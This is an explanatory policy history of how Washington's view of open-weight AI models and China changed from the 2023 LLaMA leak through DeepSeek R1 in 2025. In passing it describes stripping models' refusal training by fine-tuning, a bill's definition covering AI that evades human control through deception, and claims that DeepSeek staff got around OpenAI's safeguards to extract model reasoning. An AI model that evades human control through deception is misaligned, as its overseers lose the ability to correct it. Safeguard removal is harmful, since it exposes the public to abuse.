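# How Washington's view of open-weight AI and China shifted from 2023 to 2025

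## Open-weight models and the alarm over Meta's Llama in 2023

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter. Researchers had shared small ones for years, but the practice became a political question in the United States in 2023, after a language model called LLaMA leaked from Meta, the owner of Facebook. (Meta spells the later versions "Llama".) Members of Congress treated free release as a danger. In July 2025, however, the White House called American open models strategically valuable in competition with other countries. Rivalry with China does not appear in the first document in this history but is central to the later ones.

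Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department shaped the policy. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), also part of Commerce, advises the president on communications and internet policy.

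### What it means to release the weights

A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and anyone who has the trained weights can run the model and change it. The program that runs them is small by comparison. At a Senate hearing in September 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that LLaMA's code was simple and not very innovative, and that the weights were the expensive part, which only large companies could produce (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

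The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers or its partners'. Users send the model questions through a website or a programming interface that other software can call. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. In 2023 almost everyone called this "open source", although many releases came without the training data.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that a company serving its own model can monitor how people use it, cut off users who abuse it, and change what the model will do (transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). Once the weights are released, the company can do none of this, because the copies are on other people's machines and releasing a corrected version doesn't change them.

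People who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Chatbots refuse dangerous requests largely because their developers trained them to in a late and fairly cheap stage of training. Someone with the weights can run another such stage, called fine-tuning, to teach the opposite. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, told the same subcommittee that training a large model might cost a hundred million dollars, while tuning a published one for a particular job, such as trolling, costs very little. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, cited a group that had modified Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, expressly to make sexual images of people who had not consented. Amodei said developers might find ways to publish weights with guardrails that are more difficult to remove, but he called that a much harder problem and wanted the advocates of open release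 to solve it.

Distillation, a related technique, means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Stanford researchers used it in March 2023 to create Alpaca, fine-tuning LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model.

### The leak and the senators' letter

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, in sizes up to 65 billion parameters. It gave the model only to researchers whose applications it approved, under a licence that barred commercial use. Meta said it wanted outsiders to study known faults of language models, such as bias, toxic output and false statements.

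The arrangement lasted about a week. On 3 March, somebody posted a link to the full model on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The model was shared through BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central server to shut down. Fortune (2023) reported days later that the leak had intensified an existing argument among AI researchers. One side wanted many people to examine these systems for flaws, and the other thought that openness mainly helps people who want to abuse them.

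On 6 June, Senators Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg as chair and ranking member of the U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta had protected the model so lightly that it should have known the weights would spread. They also pointed out that Meta's chief AI scientist had described open models as key to the company's commercial success. The harms they expected were spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. They complained that Meta had published very little about its safety testing, while OpenAI had published longer documentation for ChatGPT and GPT-4.

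To show the danger, the senators compared how Meta's LLaMA and OpenAI's ChatGPT responded to a request for a note in which the author pretends to be someone's son and begs for money. LLaMA wrote the note, but ChatGPT declined. LLaMA also gave answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism.

That comparison is weaker evidence about openness than it seems, because the two models differed in safety training. ChatGPT was a finished product that OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests, while LLaMA was a raw research model that had not gone through that stage. Meta could narrow this gap while still releasing its models openly, and it soon did. By LeCun's account, Meta filtered the training data for Llama 2, which came out in July 2023, and a separate team spent thousands of hours trying to make the model misbehave. The senators also argued that a developer can update and control a centralised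 model when abuse appears, whereas a released model stays available to bad actors for good. This argument does bear on openness, and the safety work on Llama 2 did not address it. The senators qualified it with the words "at least at this stage" and acknowledged that people had already used the closed ChatGPT for malware, phishing and fraud.

The letter is friendlier to open release than its reputation might suggest. Blumenthal and Hawley wrote that open software and data can be an extraordinary resource for science, that a larger community can find and fix weaknesses, and that access to a full model allows research that is harder to do with closed systems such as GPT-4. They also worried that concentrating AI in a few firms would stifle competition and entrench incumbents.

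Then came nine questions, with answers due in nine days. The senators wanted to know:

- what risk assessment Meta had made before release, how many researchers it had approved, and how it had vetted them;
- what it had done since the leak to track the model or limit the damage, including any takedown notices;
- whether it had considered giving researchers access through an interface or a restricted environment that Meta controlled;
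- whether it had a rule for when a model is too capable, or too large, to publish.

The last two questions had little to do with openness. They concerned Meta's use of its customers' personal data for training.

The letter warns about spammers, fraudsters and cybercriminals, but doesn't mention China or any other foreign government. Hawley was already concerned about Chinese AI. The next day, the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (2023) called for blocking AI chips and technology from China and banning American companies from aiding China's AI development, a position he turned into a bill in 2025. The announcement also mentions the letter to Meta but doesn't connect it to these proposals. Hawley treated the leak of Meta's model as a matter of consumer harm.

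### The reply from open-source advocates

The replies that VentureBeat, a technology news site, gathered that week were mostly hostile. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the letter a "nasty gram". He said it proposed no rule but carried an unspoken "or else". He expected lawmakers to pressure the platforms that host open models next, which would let Congress regulate open source without passing a law. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was building open models, criticised the list of harms. Prakash, who had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, said spammers had much cheaper tools than a language model. He added that society does not restrict programming languages, although people use them to write malicious programs.

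Prakash had a business interest in the outcome, but his point about spam is still a good one, because the letter contains no argument that LLaMA gives spammers anything existing tools don't. Thierer's prediction held up less well, at least for Meta, which released Llama 2 six weeks after the letter with fewer restrictions than before and allowed commercial use.

Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, took a milder view. He accepted that people could use LLaMA for disinformation or spam, and he wanted norms for the whole field. But he did not consider its release an unacceptable risk, because LLaMA was smaller and weaker than the best closed models and not dramatically larger than open ones already in circulation. He also noted that a state-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had just published a better model, Falcon, so LLaMA's release had made little difference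 to how fast such models spread. William Falcon, the head of the software company Lightning AI, who had no connection to the model, asked what Congress proposed to do about the Emirati release, which it could hardly forbid. This brought foreign countries into the dispute as suppliers of open models and as a reason for Congress to hold back, though nobody quoted in the article mentioned China.

### When China entered the argument

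Blumenthal and Hawley held their next hearing on 25 July. Near the end, Blumenthal described the letter and asked the three witnesses for their views on open release. Bengio said that publishing a dangerous system lets any bad actor use it, including people with little expertise and computing power. Earlier in the session he had gone further, suggesting that governments stop the release of more large pretrained models, which he thought feasible because so few companies could make them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted legal liability. He said that a company that sold enriched uranium in supermarkets would bear some blame for a bomb made from it, even if the packet carried a warning.

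Amodei said that the risks from the open models released so far were "relatively limited" and that smaller ones probably did more good than harm, but he worried about where the technology was heading. Anthropic had spent six months studying whether AI could help people make biological weapons, and had found that current tools could fill in some of the missing steps, though unreliably. He expected AI to be able to fill in all of them within two or three years. In July 2023, the case against open weights relied heavily on forecasts like this one about future models.

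Senators and witnesses also spent much of the same afternoon on China, as a separate subject. Hawley asked where chips come from and what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to the supply. Blumenthal asked who America's closest competitors were. Russell, just back from a visit, replied that people had slightly overstated the Chinese threat and that Chinese laboratories were mostly building inferior copies of American systems. Amodei came closest to connecting the two subjects when he said, in answer to Hawley's question on chips, that somebody could steal a finished model or release it "in an uncontrolled way". He then discussed theft by states and criminals. No senator asked whether Chinese laboratories were using LLaMA.

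On 19 September 2023, Mark Warner, the Democratic chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, opened a hearing by saying that publicly releasing weights and code helps foreign governments as well as startups and hobbyists. He expected those governments to use American companies' releases for military and intelligence purposes. He later asked Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, about the risk that China's military and intelligence services would learn from models "released into the wild".

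Ding answered that he favoured openness for basic architecture, comparable to the protocols of the internet, because it helps a technology spread through an economy. He was less convinced about openness for specific, powerful models. For those he preferred OpenAI's arrangement, in which the company controls the interface and can set rules, and he pointed out that developers in China could not use ChatGPT. He also advised the committee to stay calm. Chinese models still did worse than ChatGPT, even on questions asked in Chinese. By his count, China had 29 universities that met a basic standard for training AI engineers, compared with 159 in the United States.

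LeCun used the same rivalry to argue for openness. He said that open platforms favour the United States because American industry adopts new ideas faster than its competitors do, and that open release was the only way he knew to make progress fast enough to stay ahead. He asked the senators not to regulate open models "out of existence". He was speaking for the company with the most to lose from a restriction, but the White House made a very similar argument in 2025.

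Senator James Lankford, a Republican, was unpersuaded and asked whether the Chinese company Alibaba was a cloud partner of Meta's. LeCun said that Meta did not operate in China, but that Alibaba had installed Llama 2 and was offering it as a service on its cloud outside the country. Ding then described a choice between a "Fortress America" that lets nothing leak and a country that accepts some leaks in order to run faster. He preferred the second, and cited satellites, where Washington had relaxed its export controls after Chinese firms bought parts from Europe instead. Lankford replied that satellites were a mature technology, while AI was still at the stage where a country should protect its first generation. Michael Bennet, a Democrat, also disagreed with Ding about space, arguing that weak export controls and careless protection of intellectual property had helped China become a near-equal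 there.

Nobody at the hearing cited a case of a Chinese military or intelligence body using LLaMA. Warner was making a prediction, and Alibaba's cloud service was commercial. Warner also had not decided that models should be closed. He noted that users had quickly gotten around ChatGPT's guardrails, and he considered this an argument for openness because friendly hackers can test an open model more thoroughly.

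On the same afternoon, a Homeland Security subcommittee heard evidence on threats from advanced technology. Mitt Romney, the Republican ranking member, asked in his written *Opening Statement* (Romney, 2023) whether the country should allow open-source models to proliferate, and whether the Chinese government supports them. The second question raised the possibility that China might publish open models, which neither Warner nor Lankford had considered. Romney left that question out when he spoke. According to the transcript, *Advanced Technology* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2023), he talked in his opening remarks about a trial period before companies release new models or make them open source, and about keeping the technology from "the world's worst actors".

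About three and a half months separate a letter that did not mention China from two hearings where China was part of the question. Some of that change may reflect which committee was asking, since Blumenthal and Hawley's panel deals with privacy and technology law, while the Intelligence Committee deals with foreign governments every day. In the meantime, Meta had also deliberately released Llama 2 openly, with a Chinese company among its distributors.

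### Section 4.6 of the executive order

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, left the dispute open. Section 4.6 covered "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The order used that term for large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The section cited both substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, and its only example of a risk was the removal of safeguards.

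Section 4.6 gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult companies, academics, civil society and others about the dangers of fine-tuning, the benefits for research (including safety research), and the voluntary, regulatory or international measures that might manage both. The Secretary then had to give the president a report with recommendations, which NTIA published in July 2024. The section did not restrict any releases or name any foreign country.

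## Export controls that stopped short of open weights, 2024 to January 2025

While NTIA prepared the report that section 4.6 of the 2023 executive order had requested, others in Washington were arguing for treating AI models as exports, with some of their evidence coming from China. *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of the finished report, cites two accounts from early 2024. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to train their own models, which performed about as well. The New York Times reported in February that China's rush into AI depended on American technology.

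The think tank was describing the reuse of Llama's architecture, which Meta had explained in public papers. A laboratory that copies the architecture still has to train its own weights, so a ban on releasing weights would not have stopped this kind of borrowing unless it also covered the papers.

In March 2024, Gladstone AI, a small consulting company, published an action plan on advanced AI that the State Department had commissioned but did not endorse. It was the most drastic proposal of the period. Gladstone wanted Congress to make it illegal to train models using more than a certain amount of computing power without government permission. It also urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison terms for offenders.

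The Commerce Department was considering a much narrower measure. Reuters reported on 8 May that officials were weighing export controls to keep closed-weight models from China and other rivals, and that they might use the computing threshold in Biden's executive order. The reported plan did not cover open models. At the time, nothing stopped an American company from selling its best closed model to almost anyone abroad.

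### The ENFORCE Act

On the same day, Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act (H.R. 8315) with one other Republican and two Democrats. BIS could already block sales of advanced chips to China. But according to a summary from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, BIS had no clear legal authority over the AI systems that companies trained on those chips, so a top American company could sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a licence. The bill would have allowed BIS to require a licence but would not have obliged it to do so. It would also have let the government control what Americans do abroad, such as working in a Chinese AI laboratory.

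The bill's interim definition of a "covered" AI system, as printed in AGORA's *ENFORCE Act* (2024), included any system that performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security and foreign policy, or that someone could foreseeably modify to do so. The examples were helping people make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. Safeguards did not exempt a system. The definition also included systems that could reasonably be expected to develop such abilities, for instance because they resembled models in which the abilities had appeared unexpectedly. Commerce would have had a year to write a permanent definition.

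McCaul argued for the bill almost entirely in terms of China. In remarks published as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024), he compared AI to the Manhattan Project and said it would decide whether China eclipsed the United States. He also promised that BIS could write controls on closed systems "without stifling U.S. innovation or affecting open-source models".

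The day before, however, the ACLU (2024), a civil-liberties organisation, had warned the committee that the bill would let Commerce "effectively ban online publication" of AI systems. The Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and New America's Open Technology Institute joined its letter. Anything on the open internet is available abroad, so posting a model could count as exporting it. Export regulations exempt "published" software, but only if the public can pass it on without restriction, and many AI developers release models under licences that limit their use. The four groups also raised the First Amendment, citing a federal appeals court that had held source code to be protected speech. They acknowledged debate over whether this protection covers parts of AI models, but pointed out that the bill covered whole systems, including their code.

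The text of the bill, as McCaul introduced it, supported the letter's claim that Commerce could restrict open models. It supported McCaul only in that it did not require Commerce to do so. The definition did not distinguish between open and closed models, and its clause about foreseeable modification fit open weights especially well. The licensing power extended to items "not subject to control under this subchapter", which could be read to include published material that existing rules did not control. McCaul was describing how he expected officials to use the power, and a later administration could have used it differently. The letter proposed a modest change, a sentence in the bill or the committee's report telling BIS to make sure that the exemption for published software covered open AI systems.

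The committee amended the bill and approved it by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May. By then it had eight Republican and four Democratic sponsors. LegiScan's *ENFORCE Act* (2024) lists no later action. The full House never voted on the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### NTIA and marginal risk

On 30 July 2024 the Commerce Department published its answer to the president, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency had received 332 public comments and held two public events. Its method was to look only at marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond what closed models and existing technology already pose. It judged benefits in the same way. A risk had to meet three conditions:

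1. It is greater when a model's weights are open than when they are closed.
2. It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to fall under the executive order.
3. It comes from future releases, over and above the models that people can already download.

The warnings about spam in the senators' 2023 letter would have failed the test. The test also weakened the argument about biological weapons, at least for now. NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, gave would-be weapon makers more help than information already on the internet, and that making a weapon takes equipment and skill that a chatbot cannot supply. The agency was less sure about cyberattacks. It thought the largest near-term effect might be on phishing and other ways of tricking people, and it noted that hackers already had many free tools.

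Some risks met the first condition. For example, users can remove a model's safeguards, and the developer can neither monitor nor recall copies. NTIA also cautioned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

Under the third condition, however, every release raises the baseline for the next one. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, none adds much marginal risk, even though the total may grow large. The agency recognised a related problem, which is that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so evidence that would justify a restriction might arrive too late to prevent the release. It proposed watching the best closed models, because open ones tend to match them within months or years. That gives the government some warning, provided that it measures the gap and can act before the gap closes.

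NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considered whether the government should restrict open weights, monitor them while building the ability to respond, or accept and even promote openness. The agency chose the second option. It found the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and recommended no restriction "at this time". It advised officials to collect evidence, including through audits that they might make compulsory, evaluate it against benchmarks and thresholds, and act if the risks grew, possibly by restricting access to models.

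### Two ways to think about China

NTIA's chapter on geopolitics names China only in its notes and otherwise refers to "countries of concern". NTIA started from the premise that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models made in other countries. A rival country that downloaded one could save the cost of training its own and spend the money on products, talent or weapons research. Without the American developer knowing, its armed forces could run the model cheaply on their own machines, even with poor network connections, for work such as recognising targets, processing intelligence or simulating combat.

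Open weights might also undercut the controls on chips. Washington had restricted advanced chips to make it harder for China to train powerful models. If American companies gave away their trained models, China would need fewer chips to get a comparable one. This is the strongest argument in the chapter for restriction, though the agency didn't discuss that a country still needs chips to run a model for many users and to train the next one.

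OpenAI's comment to NTIA gave a practical example in favour of closed weights. Working with Microsoft, the company had found and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using its models, which it could not have done if the hackers had run the models on their own hardware. NTIA accepted the example but also noted that the hackers had chosen a closed model although open ones were available.

The benefits in the chapter also depend on American models being the best available. If foreign developers can build on a good American model for free, they have less reason to create their own or to adopt one from a country of concern. NTIA expected wide use of American models to strengthen American influence over AI standards and to improve relations with allies that favoured openness. It listed South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland among these allies. It hoped that models built on American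 ones would be more likely to respect democratic values, but said this was not guaranteed. NTIA also said that nobody knew how much American open models helped rival militaries, which was the central question.

Both halves of the chapter depend on the premise that China lacks strong models of its own. Once China has them, keeping American weights from it achieves less, and there is real competition over whose open models the rest of the world uses. The premise came under strain in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model.

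### Llama in Chinese military research

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper in which Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, described adapting an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model for military use. Senators had predicted this kind of use in 2023. The researchers called their model ChatBIT and intended it to gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Meta replied that its terms prohibited military use and that the researchers had no authorisation, but it had no way to enforce those terms on a copy running in China.

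The case proves that Chinese military researchers used Llama, but it is weak evidence that they gained much. They trained the model on only about 100,000 military dialogues, which Meta's head of AI research called a drop in the ocean, and the base model was small and out of date. Under NTIA's test, their gain should be measured against what they could have done without Llama. By late 2024, Chinese companies such as Alibaba were publishing capable open models.

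Three days later, Meta announced it would make Llama available to American national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. This required an exception to the same ban on military use. Meta argued that widespread adoption of American open models served the country's security and economic interests, much as its chief AI scientist had told the Senate a year earlier.

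### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the Biden administration's last week, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country. This was the first American export control aimed specifically at model weights. BIS issued it under the export-control law that McCaul had wanted to amend, so the gap in that law had not stopped the agency from acting.

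The control applied to closed models trained with 10^26 or more calculations, a count officials used as a rough measure of a model's power. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories could receive the weights without a licence if they met security conditions and did not keep them in China or another country under an American arms embargo. For most other recipients, BIS would apply a presumption that it should refuse a licence. The rule put no new restrictions on foreigners using the models through an online service.

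BIS excluded published weights altogether. It gave several reasons:

- no known open-weight model had reached 10^26 operations;
- the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, partly because they had used less computing power and partly because closed developers had better methods that they kept secret;
- open weights let small companies build products such as translation tools, and let independent researchers study risks and defences.

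It concluded that "for now" the benefits outweighed the risks, and cited NTIA's recommendation to keep watching.

Under the rule, an American company with a closed model above the threshold would have needed a licence to give the weights to a single firm in India, but not to post them online for everyone, including the Chinese army. The rule's guidelines for data centres, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), likewise left companies free to publish weights intentionally. The arrangement relied on companies having commercial reasons to keep their best models to themselves. The exclusion also used the existing legal definition of "published", which the civil-liberties groups had feared would not fit AI models released with conditions attached.

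The control also exempted a closed model from licensing if it was trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the best published model. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free. As the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* observed, this let the threshold "float upwards" as open models improved. A single powerful release from any country could therefore free a whole class of closed American models from control. NTIA's third condition had the same one-way effect, but this time it was written into a regulation.

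### When a model built on open weights needed a licence

BIS also had to decide what happened when a company took a published model, trained it further and kept the new version closed. The company needed no licence as long as the additional training stayed within an allowance. The allowance was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a reference figure, whichever was higher. The reference figure was the number of operations needed to match the best published model, and not the number that had gone into the particular model the company started from. (The explanation at the front of the rule gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25, but the regulation itself has 2.5 × 10^25.)

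Suppose the best published model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and matching it would take the same number. A quarter of that is 2.25 × 10^25, which is less than the fixed amount of 2.5 × 10^25, so the allowance is the fixed amount. If a company downloads the model and adds 2 × 10^25 operations, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, above the general threshold, but the company needs no licence because the addition is within the allowance. If it adds 3 × 10^25 instead, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, the addition exceeds the allowance, and the closed version needs a licence.

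If somebody then publishes a much stronger model, one that would take 2 × 10^26 operations to match, the allowance rises to 5 × 10^25 and the company's model is no longer controlled. It would be exempt even without the higher allowance, because its total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations is now below the reference figure of 2 × 10^26. The company could also have avoided the licence at any point by publishing its version.

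The rule also covered distillation. If more than ten percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data. If that other model was closed, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it. A small model distilled from a very large closed one could therefore cross the threshold, although its developer could still avoid the control by publishing the weights.

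In a February 2025 analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, Harithas (2025) warned that the rule might push other countries towards open models as an "escape hatch". Countries outside the favoured group faced limits on American chips and closed weights, but not on open models. Their turning to open models would have suited Washington while the best ones were American, but less so if they chose Chinese models instead.

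Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. These complaints were mainly about chips and diplomacy, and none concerned the rule's treatment of open weights. The decision also ended the licence requirement for closed weights.

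## DeepSeek and the two responses to it, January to July 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office and less than a week after BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. A week later American technology shares fell sharply, and two days after that a senator introduced a bill to cut American AI off from China. Others in Washington and the industry concluded that the United States needed better open models of its own.

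### What DeepSeek released

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the approach in 2024 with o1, a closed-weight model. DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 performed "on par with OpenAI-o1" and released it under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell a model with almost no conditions. DeepSeek also invited others to train their own models on R1's outputs, a practice OpenAI's terms forbid for its own models. DeepSeek had already used R1's outputs to train six smaller models, starting from open ones by Meta and Alibaba.

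The results that Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1* support the claim of parity in mathematics and much of programming, but less so in science and general knowledge:

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
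| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

The o1 figures are OpenAI's own, because DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. On 24 January, R1 also tied for first with o1 and a Google model in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers.

The reported cost caused more surprise than the scores. R1 builds on V3, which DeepSeek had published in December. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says training V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. A later version of the R1 paper put the extra training for R1 at $294,000. The total of about $5.9 million excludes earlier research, trial experiments, salaries and the price of buying the chips.

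News reports compared the $5.6 million, which covered one training run, with the billions that American companies had spent on whole research programmes. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes a fairer comparison. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million hours of chip time to train, on better chips, and performed about as well as V3 or worse. V3 therefore needed about an eleventh of the chip time, a large saving but far smaller than the thousandfold one that the news comparison implied.

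### The market and the president

By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT on Apple's App Store. Investors worried that cheap models would reduce demand for chips and data centres. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent that day, wiping out $593 billion of its value according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff*, or $589 billion according to The Edge Singapore. Either figure was the largest one-day loss any American company had suffered, about twice the previous record. The Nasdaq fell 3.1 percent. Nvidia's shares rose almost 9 percent on Tuesday.

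Trump told House Republicans on Monday that the release "should be a wake-up call for our industries", The Hill reported in *Trump: DeepSeek 'wake-up call' for US tech giants*. He also said it could be "very much a positive development", because American companies might reach the same results for less money. David Sacks, his AI adviser, wrote on X that R1 showed the race would be very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order. Neither man proposed restricting open models.

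### The assumption that R1 damaged

Most earlier proposals assumed that the United States had the best open models, that China copied them, and that withholding American weights would therefore slow China down. NTIA based its 2024 analysis on a version of this premise. With R1, a Chinese company had an open model close to the best closed American one, and American companies were downloading it. Microsoft added R1 to its cloud service on 29 January. The think tank CSIS, in *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, concluded that China had "nearly closed the gap".

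R1 also exposed a weakness in using training operations to measure a model's power. A common rule of thumb estimates those operations by multiplying six by the number of parameters the model uses for each word fragment and the number of fragments in its training data. For V3 that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is about one-thirtieth of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold.

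The older view persisted. At his confirmation hearing on 29 January, Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, complained that DeepSeek had relied on Meta's open platform and Nvidia's chips. If the Chinese wanted to compete, he said, they should "stop using our tools to compete with us". He was partly right about Meta, since some of DeepSeek's six small models were built from Llama. But R1 was built from V3, which DeepSeek had trained from scratch, so a ban on releasing Llama's weights would have prevented some of the small models but not R1.

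### Did DeepSeek copy American models?

Some people replied that R1 was less of a Chinese achievement than it looked, because DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models. On 28 January Sacks told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" of distillation, but he did not describe any. OpenAI said it was "reviewing indications" that DeepSeek might have distilled its models. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) gave the most specific account at the time, citing unnamed sources who said Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed were connected with DeepSeek extract a large amount of data through OpenAI's programming interface the previous autumn.

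Users had also noticed that DeepSeek's model sometimes called itself ChatGPT. In *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (O'Brien and Chan, 2025), Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official at CSIS, said DeepSeek had probably trained on millions of ChatGPT conversations. The model's use of the name is weak evidence of this, since chatbots often invent facts about themselves and the web contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT. In the later version of its paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that some of the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but said it had not included them on purpose.

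DeepSeek's account of its method gives some reason to doubt that R1's reasoning was mainly copied. In a first experiment, the company trained V3's base model on problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and rewarded it when a program confirmed that the final answer was correct. The model saw no worked examples at this stage, and its score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Copied text could still have improved the base model, and outsiders could not check because DeepSeek did not publish its training data.

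By April OpenAI was making a more serious accusation. An unnamed executive told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, according to CyberScoop. American companies also told the committee that DeepSeek staff had used aliases to buy dozens of accounts. The records behind these claims stayed private, and the dispute continued into 2026, when OpenAI again linked distillation to the loss of America's lead (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI had an obvious interest in the charge, and it was defending lawsuits from publishers and authors over its own training data. Lutz Finger, a technology investor who lectures at Cornell, thought distillation likely but called the industry's complaints ironic, "or even hypocritical".

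Even if the accusation that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models is entirely true, it isn't a reason to restrict open weights, because OpenAI had kept its weights closed and distillation needs only a model's answers. Better checks on who buys access to closed models would address distillation.

The evidence on chips was also incomplete. Nvidia had designed the H800 for the Chinese market and could sell it there legally until October 2023. High-Flyer, the hedge fund from which DeepSeek grew, had said in 2022 that it owned 10,000 Nvidia chips more powerful than the H800, bought before Washington restricted them. So DeepSeek depended on American hardware, but nobody had shown publicly how much of it, if any, was smuggled. Before R1, DeepSeek's chief executive had said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. That suggests the controls were slowing the company down,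 though they had not stopped it from building a model near the frontier. Dario Amodei of Anthropic drew the same conclusion in an essay in late January and asked for tighter controls. But *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek*, by researchers at the University of Virginia, argued that such controls can push a rival to innovate in ways that erode the American advantage.

### Cutting ties and excluding Chinese models

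Senator Josh Hawley introduced the most sweeping bill, S. 321, on 29 January. His 2023 letter about Llama had not mentioned China, but in the press release *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025) he argued that every dollar and "gig of data" flowing into Chinese AI would be used against the United States. The text, as printed in AGORA's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), would:

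- ban imports of AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, and exports of either to China, 180 days after enactment;
- forbid Americans to do AI research in China or with Chinese universities, companies or government bodies, with fines of up to $100 million for organisations and $1 million for individuals;
- forbid Americans to own shares in, or lend to, Chinese AI companies that help the military, build surveillance tools or are implicated in human rights abuses.

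Organisations and people who broke the research ban would also lose federal contracts and grants. Anyone who wilfully broke the import or export ban would face the criminal penalties in existing export-control law, which include up to 20 years in prison.

Some news reports warned that Americans could therefore go to prison for downloading DeepSeek. The bill counted software as technology, so deliberately downloading R1's weights from a Chinese server would plausibly have broken the import ban, although the bill did not mention downloading or define "importation". It is less clear whether the ban would have covered downloading them from an American website that already had them. The bill would not have punished people for keeping a copy they already had, because it banned importing, not possession. The Commerce Department would have had to settle such questions in regulations.

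S. 321 had no cosponsors when Hawley introduced it and no companion bill in the House, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. Narrower measures drew support from both parties. On 3 February Hawley and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked Lutnick to update and enforce the export controls. On 7 February eighteen House members, led by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Darin LaHood, introduced the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025). It would require federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's app from their equipment, much as they had removed TikTok, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

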